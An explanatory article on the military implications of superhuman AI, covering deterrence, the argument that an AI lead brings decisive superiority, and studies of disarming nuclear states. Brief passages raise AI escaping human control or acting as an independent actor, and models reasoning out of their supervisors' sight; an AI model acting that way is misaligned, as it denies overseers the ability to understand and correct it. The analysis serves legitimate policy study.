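# Military implications of transformative and superhuman AI

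## What superhuman AI, military power and deterrence mean

Research on the military implications of transformative and superhuman AI asks how the balance of power between states, and the control of armed force within them, would change if machines matched or exceeded people at most kinds of thinking. It draws on security studies, which has studied nuclear weapons for eighty years, and on the much newer study of advanced AI. Some researchers expect that the first state to get such AI could overpower every rival. Others expect nuclear weapons, slow manufacturing and slow military adoption to limit that state's advantage. A fair part of the disagreement comes from people using terms such as "superhuman AI", "military power" and "deterrence" differently.

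### AGI, superintelligence and the intelligence explosion

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. A cognitive task is roughly anything a person could do at a desk with a computer and a telephone, such as writing software or planning a supply route. OpenAI's 2018 charter instead defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, much of which is physical. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, uses a scale that runs from systems about as good as an unskilled person to systems better than everyone. The choice of definition matters for war because, under the desk-work definition, a country could have AGI and still need people to load its guns.

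Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. That is close to the definition that the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave in *Superintelligence* (2014), but news articles use different ones. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* defines it as AI that surpasses people in every domain, while UA.News' *Pentagon renames AI office the Superintelligence Office* defines it as AI that surpasses human intelligence overall. A system that was better than every human at design, hacking and planning but bad at humor would meet the second definition but not the first, and that weakness would not matter to a military. Bostrom also pointed out that a machine could count as superintelligent without having deeper thoughts than a person, if it thought the same thoughts much faster or if a million copies of it worked together.

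Transformative AI is AI that changes economies and societies on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. The definition depends on the AI's effects rather than its abilities, so cheap AI that ran factories well would qualify even if it were poor at scientific research. A superintelligence that had not been used outside the laboratory would not qualify yet.

An intelligence explosion is rapid, self-reinforcing progress in which AI systems do the work of improving AI. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. When AI systems do the research, better AI means more research effort, but better methods also get harder to find. If the effort grows faster than the difficulty, each doubling of ability takes less time than the one before, for example twelve months, then eight, then a little over five. If every doubling took two thirds as long as the last, infinitely many doublings would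 take only 36 months in total. In practice something would stop this, perhaps a shortage of chips or electricity, or experiments that can't be sped up. If the difficulty grows faster, the doublings might take twelve months, then sixteen, then twenty-one, and progress continues without an explosion. Writers disagree about which case would occur, and about whether the term covers only better software or also chips and factories.

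The advantage a state gains from a lead in AI depends on the doubling time, which is how long AI capability takes to double. If one state is six months ahead of another and capability doubles every two years, the leader's systems are about 1.2 times as capable as its rival's. If capability doubles every month, they are 64 times as capable. Defence news now covers the prospect of such rapid growth. In *'I was seriously wrong'*, Croxton (2026) reported in November that some experts expect superintelligent AI as soon as 2027, and that AI's contribution to research could start a runaway loop.

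### The US government's "Super Intelligence"

Since September 2026 Washington has used a nearly identical phrase, "super intelligence", to mean artificial intelligence. President Donald Trump called for the United States to adopt the new term at the UN General Assembly on 22 September, because "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. A week later the White House issued *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order that requires federal agencies to use the term in letters, reports, websites and policy documents.

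Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* carries the full text of the order. Its third section defines "Super Intelligence" the same way federal law already defines "artificial intelligence". That law, which govinfo hosts, covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals that people set, including spam filters and the route planners in phones. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new legal definition, so the official meaning may change.

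The armed forces quickly adopted the rule. *A 'super' rebrand* (Simkins, 2026) describes an October Navy memo that extends it to operation orders, wargame documentation and strategic assessments. On 13 November the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office. Its head, Cameron Stanley, said in the announcement that the mission was to "ensure decisive military superiority across every domain" (*Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office*, Newsroom America, 2026). According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*, existing programmes and industry partnerships continue unchanged, including the Maven Smart System for intelligence and targeting and a central data hub. An official paper about "SI" and military superiority may therefore be about a database. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence'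 means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate.

Outside the executive branch, the older sense of "superintelligence" is still in use. The day after Trump's UN speech, Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) covered a plan by two progressive members of Congress to prohibit superintelligence, by which they meant one particular type of AI. The meaning therefore depends on who is using the term. In US agency documents from after September 2026, "super intelligence" means AI of any kind, while in technical papers superintelligence still means a machine far beyond human ability, which does not exist.

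### The parts of military power

Military power is the ability to get one's way by force or the threat of it. Dividing it into forces, production, research, command and the will to fight is useful because AI could affect each at a different speed.

Forces are the soldiers and weapons that do the fighting. Ukraine's defence ministry said in August 2026 that its troops were using more than 70 AI and computer-vision systems to strike targets, according to Thorne's *Why the most dangerous AI may be the one we trust*. Some of these systems let a drone finish its attack after jamming cuts its link to the operator.

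Production replaces the equipment that forces lose. American factories built about 300,000 military aircraft between 1940 and 1945, well over twice Germany's output, and German skill in designing aircraft could not make up the difference.

Research can give one side weapons that the other lacks. The Manhattan Project turned recent physics into an atomic bomb in about three years, from 1942 to the test of July 1945.

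Command means finding out what is happening, deciding what to do and getting people to do it. Thorne cites a CNN investigation of an incident in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. A US analyst used a chatbot to assess intelligence about a Chinese ship, and the chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship when an official caught the mistake. Thorne takes this as evidence that AI can cause a disaster without being superintelligent if people trust it, and that seems right.

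The will to fight can outweigh all the other elements of military power. In August 2021 the Afghan army collapsed within weeks, although it was larger on paper than the Taliban and much better equipped.

A gain in one part of military power does not automatically improve the others. Britain sent the first tanks into battle in September 1916, and armies spent the next two decades working out how to use them well. An integration bottleneck is anything that delays turning a working technology into usable fighting power, whether in testing, procurement, training or doctrine (an army's agreed way of fighting). Research by superhuman AI would not remove these delays unless it also changed how armies test, buy and train.

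### How nuclear deterrence works

Under nuclear deterrence, one state holds back from attacking another because it expects nuclear retaliation that would do it more harm than the attack could justify. The threat works only if the victim would still have nuclear weapons after the worst attack its enemy could launch, which is why much of nuclear strategy is about hiding weapons.

A disarming first strike is an attempt to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival can use them. The attacker would have to locate every silo, bomber, mobile launcher and submarine, and keep track of them until its warheads landed. It would have to hit them all almost at once, because some missiles can be launched with only a few minutes' warning. If any forces survived, it would have to shoot down their missiles in flight or stop launch orders from reaching those forces. Its leaders would have to be confident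 beforehand that all this would work, without having rehearsed it.

Even an attacker that is very likely to destroy any given weapon may be unlikely to destroy them all. Suppose a rival has 200 weapons, each in a separate place, and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying all of them is 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13 per cent, and on average two survive. If the chance for each weapon is 99.9 per cent, the chance of destroying them all rises to about 82 per cent, so nearly one attempt in five would still leave the rival able to fire back. This assumes that each shot succeeds or fails independently of the others. In a real attack, the outcomes would be linked. A single submarine that the attacker had lost track of could carry dozens of warheads, and a single break in the rival's command network could prevent a large part of its force from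 firing.

Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with devastating nuclear force after suffering a first strike. Britain relies on submarines for this and has kept at least one on patrol since 1969, so an enemy that destroyed the whole country would still face the missiles on board.

The threat of retaliation restrains even a much stronger state, because a country can retaliate without being able to win a war. A weak country with a few warheads that would survive an attack cannot stop a great power's tanks or match its economy, but it can destroy some of its cities. French strategists of the 1960s, with the Soviet Union in mind, called this the deterrence of the strong by the weak.

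Views differ widely on how much surviving force is enough to deter an attack. In the late 1960s the US defence secretary Robert McNamara wanted enough to be certain of destroying a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. McGeorge Bundy, who had been national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, argued in 1969 that real political leaders would regard the loss of even one city to a hydrogen bomb as a catastrophic blunder. If Bundy was right, a strike that destroys 99 per cent of a rival's weapons is still not worth launching, and AI would have to make a first strike nearly perfect to undermine deterrence. If some leader would accept losing a city or two, a much less effective strike could be enough.

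Deterrence has limits as well. India and Pakistan fought at Kargil in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons, and each relied on the other to keep the fighting small. Deterrence also weakens when a state fears losing its second strike, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Such a state might launch a preemptive attack against a threat its leaders believe is imminent, or a preventive attack to stop a rival from becoming more dangerous later.

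A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so. Against a nuclear-armed rival, the leading state would have to destroy, block or otherwise get around the rival's second strike, because it would still face nuclear retaliation even if it won every conventional battle.

### AI at the end of 2026

The best-known measure of general AI ability, developed by the non-profit AI testing group METR, is how long a task an AI can handle. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, the tasks come mostly from software and machine-learning engineering. METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, then has the AI attempt each one several times. It fits a curve to the results, in which the chance of success p falls as the human time t grows: p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β). Here β sets how steeply the chance falls, and h is the 50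 per cent time horizon, the task length at which the AI succeeds half the time.

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had a horizon of about three and a half minutes. In May 2026 METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, though it warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that figures above 16 hours are unreliable. METR (2026) had already noted in January that it had relatively few tasks left that the newest models could not do. In March, METR (2026) calculated that one modelling change, capping task length at eight hours, would lower the 50 per cent horizons by 10 to 15 per cent. A 16-hour horizon means an even chance of finishing two working days' worth of fairly tidy technical work. That is remarkable, but it is a long way from running a supply command, where the goals are vague and failing half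 the time would be unacceptable.

The research institute Epoch AI combines many tests into one Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scored 125.8 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 150. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) gives OpenAI's newest flagship model a score of 167. The scale has no natural zero, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Scores have risen by roughly 16 points a year since GPT-5, compared with a trend of about 14 a year since late 2024. Progress on this measure is fast and fairly steady, with no sign so far of the shrinking doubling times that would mark an intelligence explosion.

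A third measure is how long a task a model can do without writing out its reasoning. Most current systems reason in writing before they answer, and people can read that text to check on them. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, from September 2026, tests what the model can do without this step. It puts the limit at probably 15 to 40 minutes, though it could be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour, because Astra gets nearly everything in the test right. The same team had earlier predicted that models would pass 7 minutes by 2028. These minutes come from a different set of tasks, so they can't be compared directly with METR's hours. They do suggest that AI can do more and more reasoning that its supervisors can't see, which would worry any army that wanted to know why a machine had recommended a strike.

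### Why the evidence is indirect

No superhuman AI has fought a war, so there is no direct evidence of what would happen if one did. Nuclear strategists have faced a similar problem since 1945. The only nuclear attacks in history hit a country that had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so beliefs about a nuclear exchange come from theory, calculation, games and close calls.

Research on AI and war uses many methods. Theorists reason about what a lead in AI would allow a state to do. Engineers calculate whether sensors could find submarines and mobile missiles, and economists model how fast robots could build more robots. Laboratories and government institutes test current AI on hacking, biology and research. Records of past weapons programmes suggest how long new weapons take to develop, and the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East provide evidence of how armies adopt ordinary AI. Researchers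 also put language models in charge of simulated crises and measure how well AI can change people's minds. Historians study coups and attacks on rival weapons programmes, game theorists model when such attacks benefit the attacker, and forecasters try to estimate when these developments will happen.

All of these methods extrapolate from what people have observed, some further than others. Calculating how many missiles would survive an attack requires few assumptions about how an AI thinks. A war game with a 2026 chatbot is evidence about superintelligence only if a vastly more capable system would behave the same way, and nobody knows whether it would.

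## The theoretical case that an AI lead brings decisive superiority

Some writers claim that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage over every other state. Their reasoning comes down to five premises:

1. One state gets ahead of all the others in AI.
2. Its AI systems take over AI research, and the lead grows.
3. The state puts the same systems to work on weapons, and many military technologies advance at once.
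4. It fields the new weapons in large numbers before its rivals catch up.
5. The new forces override the rivals' defences, including their nuclear weapons.

Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) call this view the dominance doctrine in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. They point out that it also assumes people can keep control of a superintelligence. Researchers who reject that assumption expect humanity to lose to the AI, whichever state built it.

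The argument works only if all of its premises are true. If each of the five premises had an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five were true would be about 33 per cent. Someone can therefore find every premise likely and still doubt the conclusion.

### How the argument developed

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom thought that whether one project gained a decisive strategic advantage depended mostly on the speed of the takeoff, meaning the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. If it took hours or days, a second project would probably not be going through it at the same time, and the first to finish would have no comparable rival. If it took decades, several projects would probably stay close together. A takeoff of months or years could produce either result. The winner could be a state, a company or the AI itself. Bostrom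 also distinguished having a decisive advantage from using it, since the United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not take over the world.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, did not assume a sudden jump in AI capability. He supposed that AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster and with many competing projects. He still saw a chance of at least 30 per cent that one project would become able to take over the world. He compared states using the Elo ratings that chess players use, in which a player rated 400 points higher has about a 91 per cent chance of winning. Kokotajlo guessed that Germany in 1939 would rate about 400 points above the entire world of 1910. He concluded that a state 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered them at several points since industrialisation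 began. If progress ran ten times faster, a lead of three years would be enough, and at a hundred times faster, about four months.

These are guesses, and his naval examples give them mixed support. Ironclad steamships did make the fleets of 1850 obsolete by the 1860s, as he notes, but France and Britain launched their first ocean-going ironclads only about a year apart.

He used a simple model to explain how a lead could grow. In his model, projects either publish their discoveries or hoard them. Everyone can use the published ones, so the project with the largest private hoard has the most discoveries to use, even if the rest of the world together makes more.

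In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo later wrote that this part was wrong because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If the leader has 30 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival finds ten new ones a year, the leader is three years ahead. If the rival speeds up to 100 ideas a year, the same 30 ideas put the leader less than four months ahead. Faster progress can therefore shorten a state's lead by as much as it shortens the lead the state needs.

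A leader that relies mostly on its own secret discoveries would escape this. Kokotajlo compares it to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the gap in metres grows but the gap in time stays at three seconds. If nine tenths of the leader's progress comes from public research, the gap in time shrinks, as if a strong tailwind were pushing both cars. When capability doubles every month, a six-month lead gives the 64-fold advantage described earlier only if the lead stays at six months. Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30 per cent of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably get far enough ahead for decisive superiority. He has since turned to preventing the race, and Lawfare interviewed him about "AI 2040", a plan he co-wrote in which the United States and China delay superintelligence by being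 very open about their AI research.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the argument to the United States and China. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his series *Situational Awareness* (2024), he imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers compressing a century of military progress into less than a decade. He thinks a lead of one to three years could be decisive, or a few months if there is a rapid intelligence explosion. He expects the advantage to hold even against a nuclear power, because superhuman hacking could cripple its forces, better sensors could find its submarines, mouse-sized drones could sabotage its missiles on the ground, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each missile it still launched.

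Similar weapons recur across this literature. Amadori and colleagues, citing several works that include *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, list new weapons of mass destruction, missile defences that would undo mutual deterrence, cyberattacks that disable a rival's ability to retaliate, drone swarms, and "fog-of-war machines" that would make battlefield information untrustworthy. *Superintelligence Strategy* presents superintelligence mainly as a way to speed up all weapons research, and says that a state that had it alone might be "as overwhelming as the Conquistadors were to the Aztecs". But better weapons were only part of the reason the Spanish won. Hernán Cortés also had many thousands of Indigenous allies, and smallpox struck the Aztec capital before it fell.

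The RAND Corporation, a research institute that does much of its work for the US government, has a more cautious version. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, presented to the US Senate a framework that he had developed with his colleague Joel Predd. It names these problems:

- AGI might suddenly produce a decisive "wonder weapon". Mitre's example is a hacking system good enough for a "splendid first cyber strike".
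- It might shift the balance of power more broadly, as armies adopt it at scale and it changes contests such as hiding against finding.
- It might act as a "malicious mentor" that teaches non-experts to make dangerous weapons.
- It might become an actor in its own right.
- The race to build it might cause instability or war.

Only the wonder weapon resembles Aschenbrenner's claim. A broad shift in power doesn't require an intelligence explosion, and it would favour the state that adopted AI best, which may not be the state that invented it. In a talk summarised in NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Mitre also warned that easing one of these problems could worsen another. For instance, a crash programme to get the wonder weapon first would add to instability.

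### The Gulf War comparison

Aschenbrenner's main historical example is the Gulf War of 1991, in which a US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. By his account, the coalition barely matched Iraq in troops, tanks and artillery, although attackers normally want three to five times as many soldiers as the defender. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. He gives the coalition's losses as 292 dead and 31 tanks, and Iraq's as 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks.

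Malkasian, in a paper for a 2021 forum on war history, counts 240 coalition soldiers killed in the 1991 Gulf War, about one in 3,700. In most earlier wars between two and five in every hundred were killed, which would have meant roughly 18,000 to 44,000 deaths in a force of the same size. American Heritage puts American losses at 147 killed in action and 467 wounded. Some totals are probably higher because they include accidents. Before the ground attack, aircraft had destroyed a fifth of Iraq's troops, tanks and armoured carriers.

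The 1991 Gulf War shows that a large army can lose very quickly to a better-equipped one. Aschenbrenner puts the coalition's technological lead at 20 to 30 years and points out that its equipment wasn't miraculous. The coalition had guided bombs, early stealth aircraft, better reconnaissance, and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms. He thinks superintelligence could open a gap that wide in one to three years.

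It is harder to say how much of the result technology explains. Biddle (1996), in *Victory Misunderstood*, argued that coalition technology and Iraqi failings produced it together. In his account, advanced weapons did so much damage because the Iraqis handled their forces badly, and a more skilled army would have given those weapons fewer openings. He rejected both the orthodox view that technology had won the war and the main rival view, which blamed Iraqi failings such as poor training and weak morale. In the Institute for Defense Analyses' *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (1997), he held to his explanation and said that it implied a very different future from the one most people had inferred from the war. US Marines fought much of their part of the ground war in M60 tanks, an older design, and lost very few, which supports his view.

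If Biddle is right, a 20-year lead would be worth much less against a competent opponent than it was against Iraq. Proponents of an AI advantage can answer that superhuman planners would also create a gap in skill. That is possible, but the US had both advantages in the Gulf War, and a lead in weapons alone would not produce the same result.

The Gulf War comparison also assumes the hardest part of the argument, that a state could go from better research to better equipment in a year or two. Before the crisis began, the coalition had already spent years buying its weapons and training with them. It then had more than five months to move its forces to the region while Iraq mostly waited. The war is evidence only about what happens once one side has fielded much better equipment.

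Iraq had no nuclear weapons either, and the coalition's aim was limited. Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another twelve years. *Desert Storm and the Lessons of Learning* (Collins, 1992) called the outcome a decisive military victory but noted that some of its political consequences were still taking shape. A quarter of a century after the war, The National Interest's *Did America Really Lose the First Gulf War?* argued that the military success may have led to a strategic defeat for the United States. Malkasian describes how Russia and China began to adapt. According to The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018), Chinese military writers concluded that their army, navy and air force needed to fight jointly, but paid too little attention to skill.

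A big technological edge doesn't always make a war short. In March 2026, FPRI's *Understanding the Third Gulf War* reported that estimates for the length of the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran ranged from weeks to months, and that the war had spread to the Gulf Arab states.

### Whether the lead would last

The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, accept that a state with very advanced AI might overpower a rival with today's AI, but doubt that it would overpower one only slightly behind. In their illustration, a state with AI at capability level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but a one-level lead might not be enough.

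Rivals could stay close to the leader by stealing its model weights, the numbers that store what an AI has learned, and running their own copy. On a five-level security scale whose top level would stop a major state's best hackers, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum place AI companies at level two or three and see no quick way to raise that level. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) also describes frontier AI research as vulnerable to espionage and sabotage, particularly by the Chinese Communist Party. A rival can also copy a model without breaking in, by training its own on the answers the leader's model gives paying customers, a method called distillation.

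Aschenbrenner agrees about the danger and expects China to steal the key algorithms, and perhaps a complete automated AI researcher, unless American laboratories lock down very soon. His conclusion therefore depends on that lockdown happening. Kokotajlo argues more convincingly that a lead could survive because leaks and spying depend on people and institutions, and so might not speed up as much as research does. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb. During a fast takeoff, a stolen model might be out of date by the time the thief had it running, and the thief would also need enough chips to use it.

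Catching up may also be easier than pulling ahead because extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, so the leader needs more of them for each advance than its followers do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who cite this argument from Brundage and Werner, leave open whether an intelligence explosion driven by better algorithms would escape it. A state that feared permanent defeat could also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres, and supporters of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) want to turn the threat of sabotage into a system of deterrence.

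### From better designs to better forces

A lead in AI must still be turned into military equipment. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Ding and Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and thought AI advances were unlikely to bring military dominance quickly. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, and robotics has improved too slowly to mass-produce them at short notice.

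The political scientist Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, adds that armies of similar quality destroy each other's equipment so fast that no system survives long at the front. An AI-run army would need constant resupply, and its success would depend on how quickly its factories could replace its losses. Opponents also adapt. In Ukraine, both sides have countered drones with targeted jamming and simple netting.

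Aschenbrenner answers that AI would run the factories as well. He imagines an economy that might grow by tens of per cent a year and produce millions of interceptors and billions of drones. But if the leader's economy grew by 30 per cent a year and an equally large rival's by 3 per cent, the leader's would be only twice the size after three years and about ten times the size after ten. A tenfold advantage would be crushing, but countries have often fought opponents with economies twice the size of their own. On these numbers, a lead of one to three years would have to prove decisive through better weapons, because production would not yet be far ahead. Aschenbrenner concedes that unknown limits of science and "many frictions" could slow things down, but replies that a decisive advantage wouldn't require "godlike advances".

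### Rivals' defences and what victory would buy

Weisiger also doubts that intelligence wins wars as reliably as people imagine. A sensible enemy acts unpredictably, and intelligence doesn't help anyone predict random choices. A genius playing rock-paper-scissors against someone who chooses at random will, on average, win a third of the games, lose a third and draw the rest. He cites the German conquest of France in 1940, where a brilliant plan was still a gamble. Had the Allies spotted the attack through the Ardennes sooner, they might have cut off the attacking army. An AGI might have come up with the same plan, but the plan would still have been risky.

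This argument works well against the idea that a superhuman general would always win with ordinary forces, but less well against the claim about new weapons, because a new weapon changes the conditions of the fight. Against that claim, Weisiger relies on countermeasures and the shortage of equipment. He is writing about AGI, while Aschenbrenner has superintelligence and automated industry in mind, so some of their disagreement comes from discussing different systems.

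Weisiger thinks AI is most likely to far outperform people in hacking. Even there, he argues, an AI has no reliable way into air-gapped systems, which have no connection to outside networks. The Stuxnet worm did reach the air-gapped computers at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, probably on USB drives, but that attack took long preparation and hit only one plant. Disabling a whole country's forces at the same moment would be far harder. He also believes that nuclear weapons remain easier to hide than to find, and that no rational leader would attempt a disarming strike.

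His last objection is that military victory doesn't guarantee political results. The United States had more than enough force in Afghanistan and Iraq and still could not set up the governments it wanted. He adds that people might resist an occupier even harder if they believed the messages reaching them were AI propaganda.

The strength of this objection depends on what the winner wants. Imposing a government on a hostile population has been hard for much stronger armies, although Aschenbrenner suggests that a dictator could use millions of police robots and mass surveillance to do it at home. Stopping rival AI programmes is a smaller task. Amadori and colleagues report that supporters of the doctrine expect the winner to do this first, by threats or by force, and that some would rather offer a deal. Aschenbrenner, for example, proposes offering China non-interference and a share of the peaceful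 benefits if it accepts limits on AI. The failures in Kabul and Baghdad are weak evidence of whether such a demand would work, particularly if the winner could destroy data centres at will.

The value of winning also affects whether states should race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model the case for racing as a game between two states. If neither races, each gets 3 points. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. Each state therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does. They argue that a race would raise the risks of losing control of AI, of misuse, and of nuclear or preventive war, so they give each state 1 point instead of 2 when both race.

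With that change alone, racing is still the better choice, since 4 is still more than 3 and 1 is still more than 0. The incentive disappears only if winning alone is worth less than 3, for example because the winner gains no real power over its rivals. Each side then does best to stay out if its rival does, so both can hold back as long as they trust each other. On these payoffs, the case for racing depends on whether an AI lead brings decisive superiority.

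### The premise that carries most weight

Of the five premises, the most important is that the leader could field its new weapons before rivals catch up. Without it, better AI research would lead to something like the broad shift in power that Mitre describes, which rivals would have time to respond to.

The leader has a window of L + C − F in which it has a new weapon and no rival can counter it, where L is its lead time in AI, F is the time it needs to turn a new design into a force large enough to matter, and C is the time a rival needs to field a counter once its own AI has caught up. With a 12-month lead, 30 months to build the force and 12 months for the counter, the window is minus 6 months, meaning the counter is ready 6 months before the force. If robot factories cut the building time to 12 months, the leader has a window of 12 months.

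Most of the objections are about one of these three numbers. Theft and distillation shorten L, cheap counters such as netting shorten C, and integration bottlenecks lengthen F. F is shortest for cyberattacks because copying software requires no factory. A sudden decisive advantage is therefore most plausible in cyberattacks and least plausible for anything that requires thousands of new ships, missiles or robots.

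The case for decisive superiority applies differently to nuclear weapons, because a nuclear-armed rival doesn't have to invent a counter. Its missiles are already on patrol or in their silos when the leader's AI starts work. The leader's chances of defeating them depend more on sensors, missiles and physics than on who is ahead in AI.

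## Technical studies of whether AI could disarm a nuclear-armed state

A state could deny a nuclear rival a second strike by finding and destroying all its launchers, disabling the command network that carries the order to fire, or shooting down the missiles launched in reply. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, set out these three approaches in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. An attacker would probably combine them, since a good missile defence can make up for a few missed launchers.

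Researchers who publish on this question rely on open sources. They can work out what an attacker would need to achieve from the physics of radar and sonar and fair estimates of how many warheads and submarines each country owns. But they don't know how often the US Navy finds Chinese submarines on patrol, or how easily a hacker could get into Russia's launch network, because governments keep such information secret. Their conclusions about how hard it would be to disarm a nuclear-armed state are therefore much firmer than their guesses about how close anyone is to being able to do it.

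### The odds of destroying every launcher

The earlier calculation for 200 weapons can be reversed to find how reliable an attacker would have to be. If a country has 100 launchers and the attacker destroys each one independently with probability k, the chance that none survives is k to the power of 100. At k = 0.99, that is about 37 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance, the attacker needs a k of about 0.9995, or about one failure in 2,000 attempts.

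To destroy a launcher, the attacker must find it, distinguish it from decoys, track it until a warhead arrives, deliver a working warhead, and do all this before the launcher fires. If each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time, k is only about 0.95, and the chance of destroying all 100 launchers falls below 1 per cent. Firing two warheads at each target compensates for duds but not for bad information. Two warheads that each work 98 per cent of the time will destroy a silo 99.96 per cent of the time, but both will miss a mobile launcher that has moved.

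The odds look better to a leader who would accept some retaliation. At k = 0.99, there is a 92 per cent chance that no more than two launchers survive. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that most academics see little value in a strike that leaves even a few warheads, because those would be devastating. US policy, however, has long favoured "damage limitation", which treats the loss of two cities as far better than the loss of 20. An AI system that raised k from 0.9 to 0.99 would cut the average number of surviving launchers from ten to one, but how much that mattered to a planner would depend largely on whether they believed in damage limitation.

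In a real attack the outcomes would be linked, which could raise or lower the odds of destroying every launcher. Suppose one AI model does all the tracking, and it locates every launcher correctly 99 per cent of the time and none of them the other 1 per cent. Each launcher still has a 99 per cent chance of being destroyed, but the chance of destroying them all rises from 37 to 99 per cent. When the model fails, the rival keeps its whole arsenal.

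Errors that affect the whole attack also limit its chance of success. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the plan contains such an error, such as a kind of decoy that fools the model, better warheads cannot raise the odds above 90 per cent. Weaknesses shared across the defender's forces help the attacker. If a cyberattack had an even chance of blocking all launches, the original 37 per cent chance of success would rise to about 68 per cent.

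### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

Silos are easy to find because they never move, so an attacker only has to hit them accurately before their missiles launch. Submarines and missile trucks survive by hiding, so better sensors and analysis could make the most difference against them.

Seawater blocks radar and most other electromagnetic signals, so navies hunt submarines mainly by sound. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide underwater, and navies must search tens of millions of square miles of noisy ocean to find them. AI could help by combining signals that are of little use on their own. Winter-Levy lists sonar, small disturbances in the Earth's magnetic field, and faint surface wakes that radar satellites might detect. Underwater drones could then follow whatever the sensors found.

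He doubts that this would be enough. An attacker would need an enormous number of drones, and current drones have low endurance and struggle to report back secretly. The defender could jam the sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Russia and China mostly keep their missile submarines near home, where their own sensors can help protect them. Winter-Levy cites the researcher Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable second-strike force for at least another 20 years. In his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon passes on a suggestion that the three largest nuclear powers could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Qinghai Lake if submarines could no longer hide in the oceans.

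The Cold War gives some reason to worry that defenders adapt late. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Winter-Levy says the United States never came near to being able to disarm the Soviet Union. But he also cites Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green's finding that the Soviets were slow to change how they built and used their submarines. Another superpower might also leave such a weakness open for years during a period of rapid AI progress.

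Missile trucks are hard to target because they can move after they are seen. A truck that a satellite saw half an hour ago, and that can drive at 60 kilometres an hour, could be anywhere within 30 kilometres, an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. If AI cut the delay between seeing and striking to ten minutes, the area would shrink to about 310 square kilometres, and the attacker would need far fewer warheads to cover it. AI is well suited to this work because governments already collect more satellite images and intercepted signals than their analysts can study, and China shows its launchers in public parades, which provides many examples for training a model.

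The defender has cheap countermeasures that don't require matching the attacker's AI. Doubling a truck's speed quadruples the area the attacker must search. Lalwani mentions decoy vehicles and netting over roads, and in a crisis the defender could attack the satellites. If nine out of ten trucks were decoys and the attacker couldn't tell which, it would need ten times as many warheads.

### Disabling command and communications

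Nuclear forces need warnings and orders, so an attacker that cut off both might not have to destroy every weapon. The American command network has more than 150 systems, including warning satellites, radars, aircraft and radio links. AI might make it easier to target airborne and truck-mounted command posts. AI would not help much against bunkers 700 metres underground, because the attacker may already know where they are and a direct nuclear hit would probably not destroy them.

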